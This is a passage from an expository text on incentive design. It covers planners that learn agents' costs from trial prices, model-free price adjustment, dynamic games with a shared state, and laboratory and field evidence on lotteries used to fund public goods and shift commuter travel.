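Coniglio and colleagues give an exact algorithm that solves a series of linear problems with yes-or-no variables, and they embed it in branch and bound to make it faster in practice. If no strategy attains the supremum, the algorithm returns one that falls short of it by at most an amount the planner chooses. In the hospital example, a planner that accepts a loss of 0.01 would offer hospital 1 a reward of 3.01.

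The optimistic and pessimistic values together give the tightest range that holds whichever equilibrium the agents play. Computing the pessimistic value doesn't imply that agents would ever agree to play the planner's worst equilibrium. With no reward, the range runs from no adoption to full adoption, so the planner's prediction depends entirely on an unjustified assumption about which equilibrium the agents will play.

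### Learning payoffs by trying prices

A planner that doesn't know the agents' payoffs can set prices and watch the response. Suppose it knows only that company 1's marginal cost of a trip has the form a + b·x₁ + c·x₂. At any equilibrium where company 1 runs trips, its price equals this marginal cost, so every trial gives the planner a linear equation:

| Prices | Trips observed | Equation for company 1 |
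|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | (4, 4) | a + 4b + 4c = 6 |
| (6.5, 1) | (4, 5) | a + 4b + 5c = 6.5 |
| (3.75, −0.75) | (1.5, 4.5) | a + 1.5b + 4.5c = 3.75 |

The solution is a = 0, b = 1 and c = ½, the company's true marginal cost. The same three trials give company 2's coefficients, and the planner can then calculate the supporting prices for any target.

Vasileiou and colleagues develop this idea for noisy data and for marginal costs that are polynomials in everyone's actions. The planner observes the actions and uses only the trials in which every action is strictly inside its limits, because at a limit the first-order condition may be an inequality instead of an equation. It then fits the polynomials' coefficients by least squares, minimizing the sum of squared errors in the equations.

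The number of coefficients grows quickly. With three agents and quadratic marginal costs, there are 10 per agent. With 20 agents there are 231.

A planner that always sets prices from its current estimates may stop learning, because the agents keep choosing nearly the same actions and the equations become nearly identical. It learns more from random prices, but they produce poor outcomes. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore have the planner switch between the two. In round t, the planner calculates how precisely its trials so far determine the coefficients. If the precision is below a threshold proportional to √t·log t, it draws a random price for each agent, observes the equilibrium and updates its estimates. Otherwise, it sets the supporting prices implied by its current estimates and leaves them unchanged.

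The number of random trials grows at the same rate as the threshold, so their share of all rounds shrinks. Between round 10,000 and round 1,000,000, the share falls to roughly 15% of what it was.

With this threshold, the squared error of the estimates shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2), with probability one. The bound on the error itself therefore shrinks like t^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The planner's regret, defined as the sum over all rounds of the squared difference between the planner's cost and its lowest possible cost, grows no faster than t^(1/2)·log t. This implies that the sum of the unsquared differences grows no faster than t^(3/4)·√(log t), so the average difference per round still goes to zero. A higher threshold would improve the estimates faster but increase the regret bound.

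Earlier work by Ratliff and Fiez guarantees that the estimates converge to the true coefficients only if the incentives keep varying enough forever. The switching rule can work with less and less variation. But Ratliff and Fiez also cover agents who follow simple adjustment rules instead of playing an equilibrium in every round.

### When the planner learns the wrong thing

These guarantees assume that the noise affects only the planner's record of the price, as when a separate statistical agency collects the data. If the agents' own costs fluctuate, the noise also changes their actions, and ordinary least squares gives biased estimates however many trials there are. Vasileiou and colleagues correct this by repeating each random price three times. The noise is independent across repetitions, so combining two of the responses removes the bias. The third response shows whether the actions are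 far enough from their limits for the trial to count. The convergence rates stay the same if the fluctuations are bounded and the range of actions is large enough.

If the planner assumes the wrong form for the agents' costs, more data won't eliminate the error in its prices. In one simulation, two agents had costs built from cosines, while the planner fitted polynomials. The error fell at first and then leveled off above zero.

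The model also assumes that agents respond honestly, playing the equilibrium for the current prices in every round. An agent that knows the planner is learning may do better by misleading it. Suppose a single agent bears a cost of x²/2 to supply x units, and the planner wants 2 units with no net payment, so it pays the agent p(x − 2). An honest agent responds to a price p by supplying x = p units. The planner learns this and sets p = 2, and the agent supplies 2 units, receives nothing and bears a cost of 2.

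If the agent instead responds to random prices with x = p/2, the planner concludes that the agent's marginal cost is 2x and sets p = 4. Between trials, the agent can then supply 4 units, receiving 8 at a cost of 8. Its payoff in each of these rounds is 0 instead of −2, and the planner gets twice the amount it wanted. Pretending lowers the agent's payoff by p²/8 in each random trial, but those trials become rare. The planner doesn't update its estimates between trials, so it never corrects the mistake. This works only if the agent can tell a trial from an ordinary round, which may be easy if prices otherwise barely change.

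### Adjusting prices without a model of the agents

Maheshwari and colleagues avoid estimating payoff functions. Their planner adjusts each agent's price a small step toward the externality the agent currently causes. In the charging example, another kilowatt-hour moved by household 1 benefits household 2 by 15 − x₂/2 cents. Without a reward, each household moves 6 kilowatt-hours and ignores a benefit to the other of 12 cents per additional kilowatt-hour. If each step closes a tenth of the gap between the reward and the ignored benefit, the first reward is 1.2 cents. The households then move about 6.5 kilowatt-hours each, the ignored benefit falls to 11.8 cents and the next reward is about 2.3 cents. Each step removes 12% of the remaining distance to the optimal reward of 10 cents, so the reward is within 0.1 cents of it after 37 steps.

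Wherever this process stops, the agents are at an equilibrium and each agent's price equals that agent's externality, so the outcome is the social optimum. Unlike the single-loop method of Liu and colleagues, the process doesn't require the restrictive assumption that the planner's cost is convex in the incentive. However, prices must change more and more slowly relative to the agents' actions, and the agents must reach an equilibrium whenever prices stay fixed. Maheshwari and colleagues give further conditions for convergence and show that some quadratic network games, competition between firms that choose quantities, and traffic routing can satisfy them.

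The planner needs only the marginal costs at the agents' current actions, so it doesn't have to predict how they will respond to other prices. But someone still has to measure those costs. The supplier's meters record how much each household moves, but not how much a crowded charger annoys the other household. Vasileiou and colleagues' scheme instead infers marginal costs from the actions alone, but the planner has to assume a form for those costs and run random trials.

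*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends learning by trial to agents whose actions change a shared state over time, such as the amount of pollution in a lake. At the start of each season, the planner announces payment rates for the state and for each agent's actions, and the agents choose plans for the whole season that form a Nash equilibrium. The planner then sees a noisy record of what happened. It always sets incentives at its current best estimate plus a random change that shrinks from season to season, rather than alternating between random and estimated incentives.

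The average excess social cost and the planner's average net payment both go to zero. The guaranteed rate is much slower when n, the number of variables that describe the state, is larger. If the random changes shrink at the best rate, the bound on the average excess cost after H seasons falls roughly like H^(−1/(2n+1)). Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many seasons when n = 1 and about 2,000 times as many when n = 5. Because this is an upper bound, learning may be faster in practice. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the planner already knows how actions change the state, which would take a separate research project to find out for a real lake.

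Neither extension handles games with several equilibria. Zhang and colleagues assume the equilibrium is unique, and Vasileiou and colleagues leave games with more than one to future work.

### Lotteries in the laboratory

Experiments can test the prediction itself, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can calculate the equilibrium. For the prize lottery, the theory predicts how ticket sales should change with the prize and with the value of the public good. Suppose each of two subjects gains 75 cents from every dollar spent on the public good. Neither would donate without a prize. With a prize of R, the first-order condition is

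R/(4s) + 0.75 = 1,

so each subject spends s = R on tickets. Sales are 2R, and R is left for the public good. Doubling the prize doubles the public good. If the good is worth nothing to the subjects, but the organizer runs the lottery anyway, each spends only R/4.

Morgan and Sefton (2000), in *Funding Public Goods with Lotteries*, found all three patterns in the laboratory. Lotteries funded more of the public good than voluntary contributions did, larger prizes worked better, and ticket purchases fell sharply when subjects didn't value the good. The last result is the most informative because it is evidence that subjects responded to the public good as well as to the prize. People who bought tickets only for the thrill of gambling would have kept buying them.

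Lange, List and Price (2007), in *Using Lotteries to Finance Public Goods*, tested a theory that allows for risk aversion and differences in how much people value the public good. Single-prize and multiple-prize lotteries both raised more money and attracted more contributors than voluntary contributions did. The best design depends on the subjects' attitudes to risk and how much their preferences differ. A planner that assumes agents are risk-neutral may therefore choose the wrong kind of lottery even if it calculates the prize correctly.

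The amount people spend has been harder to predict than the direction in which it changes. Chowdhury and colleagues report that in contests with raffle odds, bids exceed the Nash prediction for risk-neutral players both at first and after repeated play. In earlier experiments that displayed the odds on a lottery wheel, average bids ranged from below the prediction to more than double it. Duffy and Matros, in *All-pay auctions versus lotteries as provisional fixed-prize fundraising mechanisms*, compared two ways of funding a public good, a lottery and an auction in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. Bids were significantly above the prediction, and the two schemes provided similar amounts of the public good.

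Overspending can reverse the ranking of an exact design and an inexact one. Take two of the street-lighting lotteries, the ordinary one with a prize of 3 and the corrected one with offsets of 1.5 and a prize of 4, and suppose both shops spend 20% more than predicted:

| Lottery | Lighting, predicted | Total payoff, predicted | Lighting with 20% overspending | Total payoff with 20% overspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
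| Ordinary, prize 3 | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.54 |
| Corrected, prize 4 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 4.40 | 2.35 |

The ordinary lottery's shortfall almost cancels the shops' overspending, but the corrected lottery has no such shortfall. A planner that expected overspending could lower the offsets, but it would need to know how much the shops would overspend, and the experimental results differ on that.

A lottery that raises more money can still leave people worse off. *Multiple Public Goods and Lottery Fund Raising* (2006) studies subjects who can support several public goods. When a lottery funds one of the less valuable goods, ticket purchases can crowd out better uses of the money, which lowers efficiency. A model with a single public good leaves this effect out.

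### Trials with commuters

Kim and Zhu cite two transport lotteries run outside the laboratory, INSINC in Singapore and INSTANT in India. The 7.5% figure for INSINC is a share of peak demand and the 20% figure for INSTANT is a share of commuters, so we can't conclude from them that the Indian project worked better.

The figures show that a prize can shift a useful amount of travel. They don't show that the commuters reached a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can calculate the equilibrium without knowing what an earlier train or a less crowded carriage is worth to each commuter. A 7.5% shift could come from people who judged their chances of winning correctly or from people who overestimated them.

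A model that fits the response perfectly may still have the interaction between agents wrong. Suppose a trial pays both households 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each increases the amount it moves from 6 to 8. The game with the shared charger predicts this, but so does a model in which the households have separate chargers, neither affects the other's choice, and the nuisance cost is slightly higher, at 1.25x².

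The two models make different predictions if the supplier pays only household 1. With separate chargers, household 1 moves 8 kilowatt-hours and household 2 stays at 6. With a shared charger, household 1 moves about 8.7 and household 2 cuts back to about 5.3, because the charger is more crowded. A trial can distinguish the models if it pays only some people and also measures what their neighbors do, but not if it pays everyone.
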